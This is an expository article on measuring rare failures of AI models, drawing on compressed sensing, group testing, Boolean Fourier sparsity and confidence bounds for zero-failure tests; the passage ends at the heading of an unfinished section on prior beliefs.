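# Sparse sampling to estimate rare failures in large AI evaluation spaces

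## Why rare failures are hard to measure

Sparse sampling, or compressed sensing, is a signal-processing technique for reconstructing a signal from far fewer measurements than it has unknown values. This is impossible in general, because a system with fewer equations than unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions. Around 2004, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho proved that it is possible when the signal is sparse, meaning that a few non-zero values describe it in a specified representation, and the measurements suit that representation. The technique is used in magnetic resonance imaging, among other applications.

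A language model reads and writes text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and there are far more possible texts than any test can cover. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the number of ten-token sequences for GPT-2 Small, by now a very small model, at about 10⁴⁷. Evaluators try some hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a well-trained model may fail on hardly any of them. A map of its failures over all possible inputs would be very large and nearly empty. Whether a few tests can recover that map, or at least the share of inputs that cause failures, depends on how the failures are distributed and on how much a single test can reveal.

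### A space of a million cells

Suppose that the situations an AI assistant may meet differ in 20 yes/no features, such as whether the user writes in English and whether the request contains code. Each combination of answers is a cell, and all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) cells make up the test space. Suppose also that the assistant fails every time on 8 of these cells and never on the rest. A run gives the assistant one input and produces one output. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, labels the output as a failure or not, and we assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. An evaluator who draws cells uniformly at random then finds one failure per 131,072 runs on average, a rate of about 7.6 in a million. A test of 1,000 runs finds no failures more than 99% of the time.

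That rate depends on the uniform draw as much as on the system. Suppose the eight failing cells are the ones where 17 particular features are all "yes" and the other three can take either value. If users in practice produce each of the 17 independently with probability 0.9, the system fails in 0.9¹⁷ of its runs, or about one in six. If that probability is 0.1, the same system, with the same eight failing cells, fails once in 10¹⁷ runs. A failure rate is therefore the probability that a run fails when situations come from a stated distribution, and it has no meaning without that distribution.

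In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton define the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when the input comes from a given distribution. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turn school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and give every way of filling the blanks the same probability. This distribution is clearly defined, though presumably no population of users asks such questions with equal frequency. The gap between the test distribution and actual use can be large in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a shift between training and deployment, whether an attacker causes it or not, can turn a rare failure into a common one. Data from a beta test narrow the gap but don't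 reliably close it, because users change over time.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In the example, a cell either always fails or never does, so failures are rare only because few inputs cause them. With a language model, failures can also be rare because its answers vary at random. In ordinary use, the model picks each token at random from a probability distribution it computes, so the same prompt can give thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one.

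In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between varying a model's inputs and sampling many outputs for each input, and show how much a safety test that does only one can miss. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to bypass a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%. The larger figures depend heavily on the accuracy of the judge, which is itself a fine-tuned model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having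 drawn a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a running example with a simpler judge. A single prompt asks a model to complete one line of code that compares two secret tokens. The safe answer takes the same time whatever the tokens are. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The judge is a parser that recognises this test. Even with only one cell, the failure is so rare that 2,000 runs typically show none.

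Deployment mixes both kinds of rarity. If q(x) is the probability that a run on prompt x fails, the failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompts users send. A model that always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others has the same p as a model that fails on every prompt once in 100,000 runs. An evaluator who draws fresh prompts and runs each one once cannot tell these models apart, however many prompts she uses, because each run of either model fails independently with probability 0.00001. If she instead runs each of 1,000 prompts 1,000 times, the first model will show no failures in 99 out of 100 such tests, while the second will show about ten failures per test. The models also need different remedies, because an input filter might stop the first model's failures but not the second's, which can occur on any prompt.

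*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses measures that distinguish the two. "Behaviour frequency" is the fraction of prompts for which q(x) exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is one in 100,000 for the first model above and zero for the second. "Aggregate risk" is the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts is run once, 1 − ∏(1 − q(xᵢ)). Over randomly drawn prompts, its expected value is the same for both models. Kim and colleagues instead suppress the randomness of outputs by running each problem several times and counting a failure only if the majority answer is wrong. The failures that remain are mostly on inputs that the model consistently gets wrong.

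### The price of direct sampling

The obvious way to measure p is to make n independent runs under the stated distribution, count the failures and divide by n. Statisticians call this direct Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is correct on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for small p is close to √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error r = 1/√(np), and so

n ≈ 1/(p r²).

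To estimate a failure rate p with a relative standard error r, an evaluator needs to see roughly 1/r² failures, however rare they are, and each failure takes about 1/p runs to find. For p = 0.00001 and r = 10%, that means a hundred failures and ten million runs, which is also the figure that Kim and colleagues give. Because r is one standard error, about a third of such tests would still be off by more than 10%. Failures that are ten times rarer take ten times as many runs to measure, so each time safety training makes a model's failures rarer, the remaining ones become harder to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, therefore call direct sampling highly inefficient for rare, severe failures.

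If a failure has probability p per run, a test with far fewer than 1/p runs will usually find no failures. Wu and Hilton note that such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Reichherzer and colleagues point out that a test with no failures supports only an upper limit on the failure rate. In their code example, the upper limits for the original model and for a version fine-tuned to write safer code were not enough to determine whether the fine-tuning had helped. It had, but measuring both rates precisely enough to show this took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

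Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. On one of their arithmetic templates, Kim and colleagues estimate failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b (at its low reasoning setting) and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At these rates, gpt-oss-20b would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 such problems about 78% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct about 54% of the time. Both could easily get perfect scores, even though the estimated failure rate of the second is 2.4 times that of the first.

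Rates this low matter because models run so many times after release. Jones and colleagues compare the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical evaluation with the billions that deployed models process each day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. The number is probably higher now, since OpenAI has reported passing a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), up from 700 million in July 2025. At the June 2025 volume, a failure rate of 0.00001 means about 26,000 failures a day, and even a rate of one in a billion means two or three. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

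Multiplying the failure rate by the number of messages gives the expected number of failures only if the evaluator measured the rate on the same distribution that the messages come from. A rate measured on requests for weapons instructions applies only to the small part of the traffic that consists of such requests. The actual number of failures can also differ from the expected number. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure. This gives an average of one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

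### Finding, locating and estimating

Finding one failure, locating all of them and estimating their rate are separate tasks, and in the example they need very different numbers of runs. An evaluator drawing cells at random finds a first failure after 131,072 runs on average. Finding all eight failing cells takes about 2.85 million runs, because the last few take so long to turn up. Estimating the rate within 10% takes 13.1 million, far more than the 1,048,576 runs needed to test every cell once, which would complete all three tasks exactly.

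Direct sampling no longer looks absurd once the space grows. If another 20 features that have no bearing on failure are added, the space has about 1.1 trillion cells, of which 8.4 million fail, so testing every cell or listing every failure is impractical. The share of cells that fail has not changed, so the estimate still takes 13.1 million runs. The one major advantage of direct sampling is that the number of runs it needs depends on the failure rate and not on the size of the space.

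Much safety testing is red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Yang and colleagues observe that finding such an input does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs. The search targets inputs that are likely to cause failures, so its success rate depends on the search method as well as the model. Conversely, a developer who has an accurate failure rate knows how urgent the problem is but may have no idea what to repair.

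### What "sparse" can mean, and what a test can see

Direct sampling does not use how the failures are arranged. To do better, a method has to assume something about the arrangement, and "sparse" can refer to several such assumptions that are easy to confuse.

The simplest assumption is that few cells fail, as with 8 in a million. It doesn't specify where those eight are. They may be scattered, or they may share 17 feature values as above, in which case a sampler that notices the shared values can concentrate its runs on them. Concentration on a few feature values is thus a further assumption, and there is some evidence for it. Kim and colleagues ran whole templates of roughly 100,000 problems each and found cases in which a single value accounted for most of the failures. On one template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures came when the number of cups of water was 1. On another,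 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when a certain fraction was 2/7. These are the most striking cases, from small models on school arithmetic. The study also excluded pairs of model and template with too few failures to analyse, so it doesn't show whether the very rarest failures cluster in the same way.

Sparsity can also mean that a few interactions between features describe the system's behaviour. If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the behaviour can be written as a sum of products of features. A system that fails whenever the request both contains code and comes with a file needs only one product, although it fails on 262,144 cells, a quarter of the space. A system that fails on only one cell, where ten features are "yes" and ten are "no", needs 1,024 terms, because each "no" enters as a factor (1 − x) and the ten factors have to be multiplied out. A system can therefore be sparse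 in cells but not in interactions, or the reverse, and a method that relies on one kind of sparsity gains nothing from the other.

A point test checks one cell, while a pooled test takes a single measurement that depends on many cells, as when a laboratory mixes blood from many people and tests the mixture. If a pooled test could show whether any cell in a chosen group fails, an evaluator could find one failing cell in the example with twenty tests, each halving the group that must contain one. An evaluator who knew that eight cells fail could locate all of them with at most 160 tests.

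An ordinary run of a language model tests only one prompt. Averaging the results of a thousand runs doesn't reduce the work, because the evaluator still has to do every run. Jones and colleagues sometimes read the probability of a fixed harmful sentence directly from the model in a single pass, which replaces many runs but still covers only one prompt.

A method that looks for failing cells one by one therefore wastes nearly every run on a cell that works. Failures are easier to find if the behaviour is sparse in interactions. The result of a run on one cell is the sum of the coefficients of all products whose features are "yes" in that cell, so a single run can carry information about thousands of unknown coefficients.

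## Theorems on recovering a sparse signal from few measurements

Compressed sensing treats the unknown as a list x of N numbers. In the running example N is 1,048,576, with one entry per cell: 1 if the assistant fails on that cell and 0 if it doesn't. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The weights of m measurements form a table A with m rows and N columns, and the readings y are

y = Ax + e,

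where e stands for the errors in the readings. When m is smaller than N, many lists fit the readings, and the theorems give conditions under which a computer can still find the true one, provided that only k of its entries differ from zero.

### Choosing among the solutions

The natural choice is the list with the fewest non-zero entries. Searching for it directly is impractical, because there are about 3.6 × 10⁴³ ways to place eight failures among roughly a million cells. Compressed sensing instead picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). Finding that list is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

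A case with two unknowns shows why this choice favours zeros. Suppose the only measurement is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), which has no zeros, while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1). Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so minimizing the sum of squares favours spreading the total over many small entries, and minimizing the sum of absolute values does not.

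Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) began *Robust Uncertainty Principles* with an experiment on a simulated medical image. They kept only the image's Fourier coefficients on 22 radial lines, with 512 samples per line. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of all the pixel values, weighted by a wave of some frequency. Setting the missing coefficients to zero, a common approach at the time, gave a picture with severe artefacts. They instead chose, among the images that matched the kept coefficients, the one with the smallest total variation, which adds up the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This recovered the original exactly. The image consists of a few areas of constant brightness, so the changes are sparse even though the pixel values are not.

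They then proved more generally that minimising the sum of absolute values recovers a signal of length N exactly, with high probability, from m randomly chosen Fourier coefficients, as long as the signal has no more than about m/log N non-zero entries. The random choice matters because a badly chosen set of coefficients can miss a signal entirely. For example, a signal of 1,048,576 entries with equal spikes at every 1,024th position has a Fourier transform that is zero except at multiples of 1,024, so someone could measure 1,047,552 coefficients and read zero every time.

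### The restricted isometry property and the error bound

Real readings contain errors, and real signals are rarely exactly sparse. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, showed that the method tolerates both if A has the restricted isometry property. This means that A roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. Formally, δ_S is the smallest number for which

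(1 − δ_S)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖c‖²

for every list c with at most S non-zero entries, where ‖c‖ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. If two lists with k non-zero entries gave the same readings, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and A would turn it into zero. A value of δ_2k below 1 rules this out.

The theorem requires δ_3S + 3δ_4S < 2. Suppose that the errors have total length at most ε, and let x_S be the list x with everything except its S largest entries set to zero. The recovered list x* then satisfies

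‖x* − x‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂ ‖x − x_S‖₁/√S,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With δ_4S = 1/5, the constants are about 12.0 and 8.8. The first term grows in proportion to the measurement noise. No method could do fundamentally better, since even an experimenter who knew which entries were non-zero would have an error of about ε. The second term measures the part of the signal that isn't sparse.

That second term can make the guarantee useless for a model whose outputs vary at random. Let each entry of x be the probability of failure on a cell, with eight cells at 1 and all the others at one in 100,000 instead of zero. The small entries add up to 10.5. Dividing by √8 and multiplying by 8.8 gives an error bound of about 33, while the eight failures together have a length of only 2.8. The theorem then guarantees nothing useful, although the actual error could be smaller. If the background probability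 is one in 10 million, the same term is 0.33 and the eight failures stand out clearly. A signal can therefore be close to zero in almost every cell and still not be sparse enough for the theorem to be useful. Noise in the cells themselves, as opposed to the readings, adds to the error because a pooled reading collects it from every cell at once, an effect called noise folding.

### How many measurements

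A random m × N matrix has the restricted isometry property with overwhelming probability when m is at least a constant times k log(N/k). Its entries can be independent Gaussians, or they can have equal size and independent random signs. The matrix can be chosen without knowing which entries of the signal are non-zero.

In the running example, k ln(N/k) is 8 × ln(131,072), or about 94. The constant factor depends on the guarantee. According to *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), 2k ln(N/k) + 5k/4 + 1 random measurements, or about 200, suffice to recover a given sparse signal with high probability. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* gives a bound of 11.7k(1.5 + ln(N/k)), or about 1,240, for the stronger guarantee that a single set of measurements works for every sparse signal.

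In principle, far fewer measurements would be enough. Candès, Romberg and Tao showed that when N is a prime number, any 2k Fourier coefficients determine a signal with k non-zero entries, which would mean 16 measurements for eight failures. But this assumes perfect readings and an unlimited search through the possible positions. Stable recovery requires more measurements. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) recounts proofs that any table of weights with a guarantee like the one above needs on the order of k log(N/k) rows. Even so, 200 pooled measurements for a million cells would be a large saving.

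Donoho (2006) reached similar conclusions by a geometric route in *Compressed Sensing*. About k log N measurements, fixed in advance, give nearly the same accuracy as knowing which k coefficients are most important and measuring only those. Donoho also proved that choosing each measurement based on earlier ones improves the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. That result applies to measurements that are weighted sums with freely chosen weights, which an evaluator of language models usually cannot take.

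### Magnetic resonance imaging and point tests

A magnetic resonance scanner has to take pooled measurements, each of which combines information from the whole image. Candès and Romberg (2006) point out in *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling* that the physics of nuclei yields samples in the Fourier domain, so the operator chooses frequencies rather than pixels. Images are sparse in other representations, such as wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales. Donoho gives magnetic resonance spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules, as an example of a suitable signal because they consist of relatively few spectral lines.

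Fewer readings mean less time in the scanner. In the abstract of a later talk, Donoho reports that compressed sensing cut children's scans from 8 minutes to about 1. However, Jones, Adcock and Hansen (2014), in *On Asymptotic Incoherence and its Implications for Compressed Sensing of Inverse Problems*, note that the theory's standard assumptions are unrealistic for many inverse problems. Only the finer wavelets satisfy the theory, because coarse ones resemble low-frequency waves too closely. The best sampling pattern therefore treats low and high frequencies differently.

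The property at issue is incoherence, which means that each measurement spreads its weight evenly over the representation in which the signal is sparse. Candès and Romberg scale each row of weights so that the average squared weight is 1, and call the largest weight in the table the coherence, μ. It lies between 1, when all weights have the same size, and √N, when a row has only one non-zero weight. The number of randomly chosen rows that suffices is proportional to

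μ² k log N.

For Fourier measurements of a signal with few non-zero entries, μ is 1 and the formula gives k log N. In simulations with wavelets at a single scale, Candès and Romberg recovered 15 non-zero coefficients from 49 Fourier measurements in all 1,000 trials.

A point test is the opposite extreme, and no measurement is worse for a signal that is sparse in its own cells. Its row has one non-zero weight, so μ² equals N and the formula requires more measurements than there are cells. This is because a test on one cell gives no information about failures elsewhere.

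In the running example, an evaluator who tests distinct cells in random order needs about 327,500 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the eight failing cells, and about 1,042,000 tests, or 99.4% of the space, for a 95% chance of hitting all eight. If the failing cells are scattered without any pattern, reacting to earlier results doesn't help her find the first failure sooner, because every result before it is a pass.

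The evaluator also cannot get around this by testing cells one at a time and adding up the results in software. *A FFAST framework for computing a k-sparse DFT* (Pawar and Ramchandran, 2013) distinguishes the number of measurements, which is the number of rows of A, from the number of samples, which is the number of columns that contain a non-zero weight. Taking 200 random sums over all the cells gives 200 measurements but requires 1,048,576 samples, each of which is a run the evaluator pays for.

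### Group testing and bundled prompts

Pooling is older than compressed sensing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed screening army recruits for syphilis by mixing the blood of several men, testing the mixture, and retesting the men individually only if it was positive. If 1% of the men are infected, groups of 11 cut the number of tests by about 80%. A pooled test gives the logical OR of the individual results, meaning it is positive if at least one member of the group is, whereas compressed sensing uses weighted sums.

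In the running example, Dorfman's scheme with groups of 362 cells needs about 2,900 group tests and at most another 2,900 individual tests. The halving scheme described earlier needs at most 160 tests. No scheme can do much better, because a yes/no result carries at most one bit and specifying which eight of the million cells fail takes about 145 bits.

Applying these theorems to an AI system requires a pooled test, such as putting 50 requests into one prompt and checking whether anything goes wrong. But the model computes its answer to each request from a text that also contains the other 49, so the bundle is a new input with its own failure probability. That probability would equal the chance of at least one failure in 50 separate runs if the requests were independent, but nothing in the way a language model works makes them independent.

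Bundling can hide failures or create new ones. One plainly harmful request might make the model refuse the entire bundle, which would hide a failure on one of the others. A failure that occurs only when the prompt contains no code disappears if another request in the bundle contains some. The length of the prompt might also cause mistakes that no single request would. Bundling wouldn't save much computation anyway, because the model still has to write 50 answers. In Dorfman's case, mixing blood samples takes almost no effort and doesn't change who is infected.

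Other forms of pooling come closer. An evaluator can run the 50 requests separately and pool only the judging, for instance by asking a reviewer whether any of the 50 answers is harmful. This saves money where human judgement is the main expense, but the number of runs stays the same and a tired reviewer may overlook a failure. Some verification methods for neural networks calculate an upper bound on the network's output over a whole region of inputs. If the bound is below the failure threshold, one calculation rules out failure in every cell of the region. But the bounds loosen from layer to layer, and in large networks they are usually too loose to rule out failure anywhere.

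A single run can also act as a pooled test of feature combinations. Suppose again that the eight failing cells are those where 17 particular features are "yes". A run on the cell where all 20 features are "yes" fails, whichever 17 features matter. The evaluator can then identify the 17 with 20 more runs, each with one feature switched to "no", because switching off any of the 17 stops the failure. This locates all eight cells in 21 runs.

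She can do this only if she knows that "yes" is the dangerous answer for every feature. If the dangerous answers could be any mixture of "yes" and "no", a random cell has a 1 in 131,072 chance of having the right 17 answers, and she loses the advantage. Real features also exclude one another (a message can't be entirely in English and entirely in French), and one feature may suppress the failure that others cause.

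### Functions with few Walsh–Hadamard coefficients

Point tests do have one use for which they are ideal. Let f(c) be the result on cell c, and for every set S of features let χ_S(c) be −1 if an odd number of the features in S are "yes" in that cell, and +1 otherwise. Any function of the cells can then be written in exactly one way as

f(c) = Σ_S a_S χ_S(c),

where a_S is the average of f(c)χ_S(c) over all cells. This is the Walsh–Hadamard transform, also called the Boolean Fourier transform. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ coefficients, as many as there are cells. Since every χ_S is +1 or −1 everywhere, a run on any cell returns a sum that weights all the coefficients equally. The coherence is 1, the best possible value, so a few randomly chosen runs can recover a function with few non-zero coefficients.

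*SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) describes a fast way of doing it, with a toy example of four features and four non-zero coefficients: 2 for {2}, 4 for {2,3}, 1 for {1,3} and 1 for {1,2,3,4}. The method first holds features 1 and 2 at "no" and runs the four combinations of features 3 and 4. The transform of the four results adds together coefficients that differ only in features 1 and 2, giving 2 from {2} alone, 5 from {2,3} and {1,3} combined, and 1 from {1,2,3,4}. The method then holds features 3 and 4 at "no" and varies the other two, which merges {2} and {2,3} into a 6. Subtracting the known 2 leaves 4 for {2,3}, and subtracting that 4 from the earlier 5 leaves 1 for {1,3}. Additional runs on shifted cells show which sums contain only one coefficient, and which coefficient that is.

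The method saves no samples on 16 cells but many on large spaces. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) gives a sample count on the order of k log₂(N/k) when there is no noise. For 100 non-zero coefficients and 20 features, this is about 1,300, ignoring constant factors. When the results contain noise, the method of Li and colleagues needs on the order of k log N samples. In *Improved Algorithms for Learning Fourier-sparse Signals*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) still list k log N as the best known sample count for discrete Fourier problems in general. SPEX, a program for explaining the outputs of language models, uses the same kind of sparsity.

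The fast algorithms assume that the non-zero coefficients lie at random positions. Whether a language model's behaviour has few non-zero coefficients is an empirical question, though for rare failures part of the answer follows from arithmetic.

### Why a rare failure has many coefficients

A trigger is a combination of feature values that makes the system fail. For a single feature i, the expression (1 − χᵢ)/2 equals 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The system that fails whenever a request contains code and comes with a file therefore has the function

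(1 − χ₁)/2 × (1 − χ₂)/2 = ¼(1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁χ₂).

A failure triggered by two binary features has four coefficients of size ¼ and occurs in a quarter of the cells. In general, a trigger on t binary features is a product of t factors, one per feature. Multiplying them out gives one term for each subset of the features, with a coefficient of plus or minus 2⁻ᵗ. Replacing a "yes" by a "no" in the trigger changes only signs. The trigger therefore has 2ᵗ coefficients of size 2⁻ᵗ and fires on a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the cells.

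If the eight failing cells share one trigger on 17 features, there are 131,072 coefficients of about 0.0000076 each. The last column below gives the result of the sample formula k log₂(N/k), with a constant of 1, for a space of 20 features.

| Features in the trigger | Share of cells that fail (and size of each coefficient) | Non-zero coefficients | k log₂(N/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 72 |
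| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 480 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 17 | 1 in 131,072 | 131,072 | 393,216 |

The number of coefficients equals the average number of random runs until the first failure. Recovering the transform therefore takes more runs than waiting for a failure, and the rarer the failure, the more runs it takes. A trigger's coefficients are also clustered, with one for every subset of the same features, so the guarantees for randomly placed coefficients don't cover them.

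Rearranging the eight cells would not help. Massoulié (2026), in *Uncertainty principles as forcing mechanisms*, gives a short proof of the classical inequality that the number of cells where a function is non-zero, multiplied by the number of its non-zero Fourier coefficients, is at least the total number of cells, N. For a function f that is 1 on K cells and 0 elsewhere, the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f², which is K/N. No coefficient can exceed K/N in absolute value, since each is a sum of K terms of ±1, divided by N. So at least (K/N)/(K/N)² = N/K coefficients must be non-zero, which is 131,072 for eight cells.

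A single trigger meets this limit exactly, while scattered failures produce more nonzero coefficients. If the eight failing cells have nothing in common, each coefficient is a sum of eight random signs divided by N. The signs sum to zero about 27% of the time, so about 762,000 of the million coefficients are nonzero.

A failure function on binary features, tested under a uniform draw, therefore cannot be both rare and sparse in its Walsh–Hadamard coefficients. Suppose an evaluator tests 100,000 distinct cells at random and sees only passes, which happens 45% of the time when eight cells fail. The set of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values that fits these results is all zeros, so the method reports a system that never fails. Noise makes recovery harder. Li and colleagues assume a fixed ratio of signal strength to noise strength, but the signal strength of a failure function,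 the average of f², is its failure rate.

### Features with many values

If every feature is binary, a rare trigger must depend on many features. A trigger that depends on three fires on at least one cell in eight, and a trigger needs 17 to fire on as few as one in 131,072. A rare trigger can depend on fewer features if they have many values. For example, if a request contains a number with 512 possible values and a name with 256, a trigger that requires one particular number and one particular name fires on one cell in 131,072 but depends on only two features.

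Allowing features to have any number of values doesn't reduce the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients. Massoulié's inequality covers every finite abelian group, so it applies to these features under the corresponding Fourier transform. The restriction is stricter for a feature with a prime number of values. As Meshulam recalls in *An Uncertainty Inequality for Finite Abelian Groups*, the number of failing values plus the number of non-zero coefficients must then be at least one more than the total number of values. If one value out of 101 causes failures, all 101 coefficients are non-zero.

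A description in terms of the values themselves does become simpler. "The number is 1 and the name is Ada" is a single product of two indicators, and there are few enough short combinations to check systematically. Take a template with ten blanks and 100 possible values for each, or 10²⁰ cells. If one value of one blank causes the failure, there are 1,000 possible causes. A hundred runs in which each blank takes each of its values once cover all of them, since every run tests ten at once. Covering all pairs of values takes at least 10,000 runs. These numbers are again the inverse of the failure rate, which is a lower bound for point tests without further clues. But the evaluator is now certain to find the failure rather than likely to, at least if the trigger causes it every time. A method that considers only combinations of one or two features can also describe a rare failure.

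In one arithmetic template from Kim and colleagues, a single value for the number of cups accounted for most of a model's failures, which suggests that such short triggers exist. But the model did not fail every time that value appeared, so testing each value once would not have been enough.

The conflict between rarity and few coefficients also depends on drawing all cells with equal probability. Suppose a system fails when two binary features are both "yes", and each feature independently occurs in one user message in 1,000. The system then fails on one message in a million in real use but on a quarter of the cells, and four coefficients describe the failure completely. An evaluator who independently sets each feature to "yes" half the time will see the failure almost at once. She can then calculate its rate in real use if she knows how often the two features occur together, but she must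 first have thought to test them.

A graded measurement can help even when few cells fail. Suppose a risk score equals the number of "yes" answers among the 20 features, and a cell fails when its score is 18 or more. Only 211 cells fail, about one in 5,000, so the yes/no failure function needs at least 4,970 coefficients. The score itself has only 21, a constant of 10 and −½ for each feature. A few hundred runs that record the score could recover it and identify all 211 failing cells, most likely without observing a failure. This prediction assumes that the score follows the same formula in the extreme cells as in the ordinary ones, and runs on ordinary cells cannot test that.

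## Bounds from counting tests and measuring coverage

An evaluator can bound the total failure rate by direct sampling without assuming anything about how failures are arranged, even if she sees no failures.

### The bound after zero failures

If each run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

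(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

If N independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of sets of N tests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N the bound is close to 3/N, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 100 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. After 1,000, the two differ by less than 0.001 percentage points.

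The bound, like the number of runs needed for direct sampling, does not depend on the number of cells. But it is often far above the true rate. In the running example, 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, nearly 400 times the true rate of 7.6 in a million.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or 2,995,731 runs, without a failure. A system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 95% chance, a system needs a failure rate of at most about one in 58 million, far below the bound the test is meant to support.

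The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most 5% of tests will produce a bound below it. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test.

### Intervals for other counts

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson extended this reasoning to any number of failures in 1934. Suppose k of N runs fail. The upper limit p_U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit p_L is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

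Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)^(N−i) = 0.025

Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)^(N−i) = 0.025

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. A computer can easily solve both equations. For k = 0, the lower limit is zero. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, and usually in somewhat more, because the count can only be a whole number.

| Failures in 1,000,000 runs | Estimate per million | 95% interval per million |
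|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row gives 3.7 instead of 3.0 because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the zero-failure bound puts all 5% on one side. With one failure, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than 200, so the rate is still very uncertain.

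The evaluator also has to fix the number of runs in advance. With one failure, a one-sided bound of one in a million takes about 4.74 million runs. Suppose she plans three million runs, sees one failure and then continues to 4.74 million without another. If she allows this extension, a system with a true failure rate of one in a million would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, either with no failures in three million runs or with one in 4.74 million. Allowing further extensions would raise this error rate more.

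### When the assumptions fail

The bound requires independent runs from the distribution that matters, and a judge that recognises every failure. Repeated runs on the same prompts can be far from independent. A model that always fails on one prompt in 100,000 will usually show no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 runs each. Putting N = 1,000,000 into the formula then gives a bound of three in a million, less than a third of the true rate. Because only the 1,000 prompts are independent draws, N should be 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.3%.

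*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. Clean runs from before the fix therefore cannot establish anything with certainty about the version after it. If a developer retrains a model until it passes a fixed set of prompts, those prompts no longer count as random draws, because the developer has chosen the model to suit them.

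A change of distribution can be even worse. When the eight failing cells share 17 "yes" answers, 1,000 uniform runs will almost certainly give a bound of 0.3%, but if users choose each of those answers 90% of the time, the system fails in one run out of six. The bound applies to actual use only if the evaluator knows the largest factor by which any situation is more common in use than in the test, and multiplies the bound by that factor. Here the factor is 1.8¹⁷, or about 22,000, which raises the bound from 0.3% to far above 100%.

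As for the judge, one that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound to 6/N.

### Adding a prior belief

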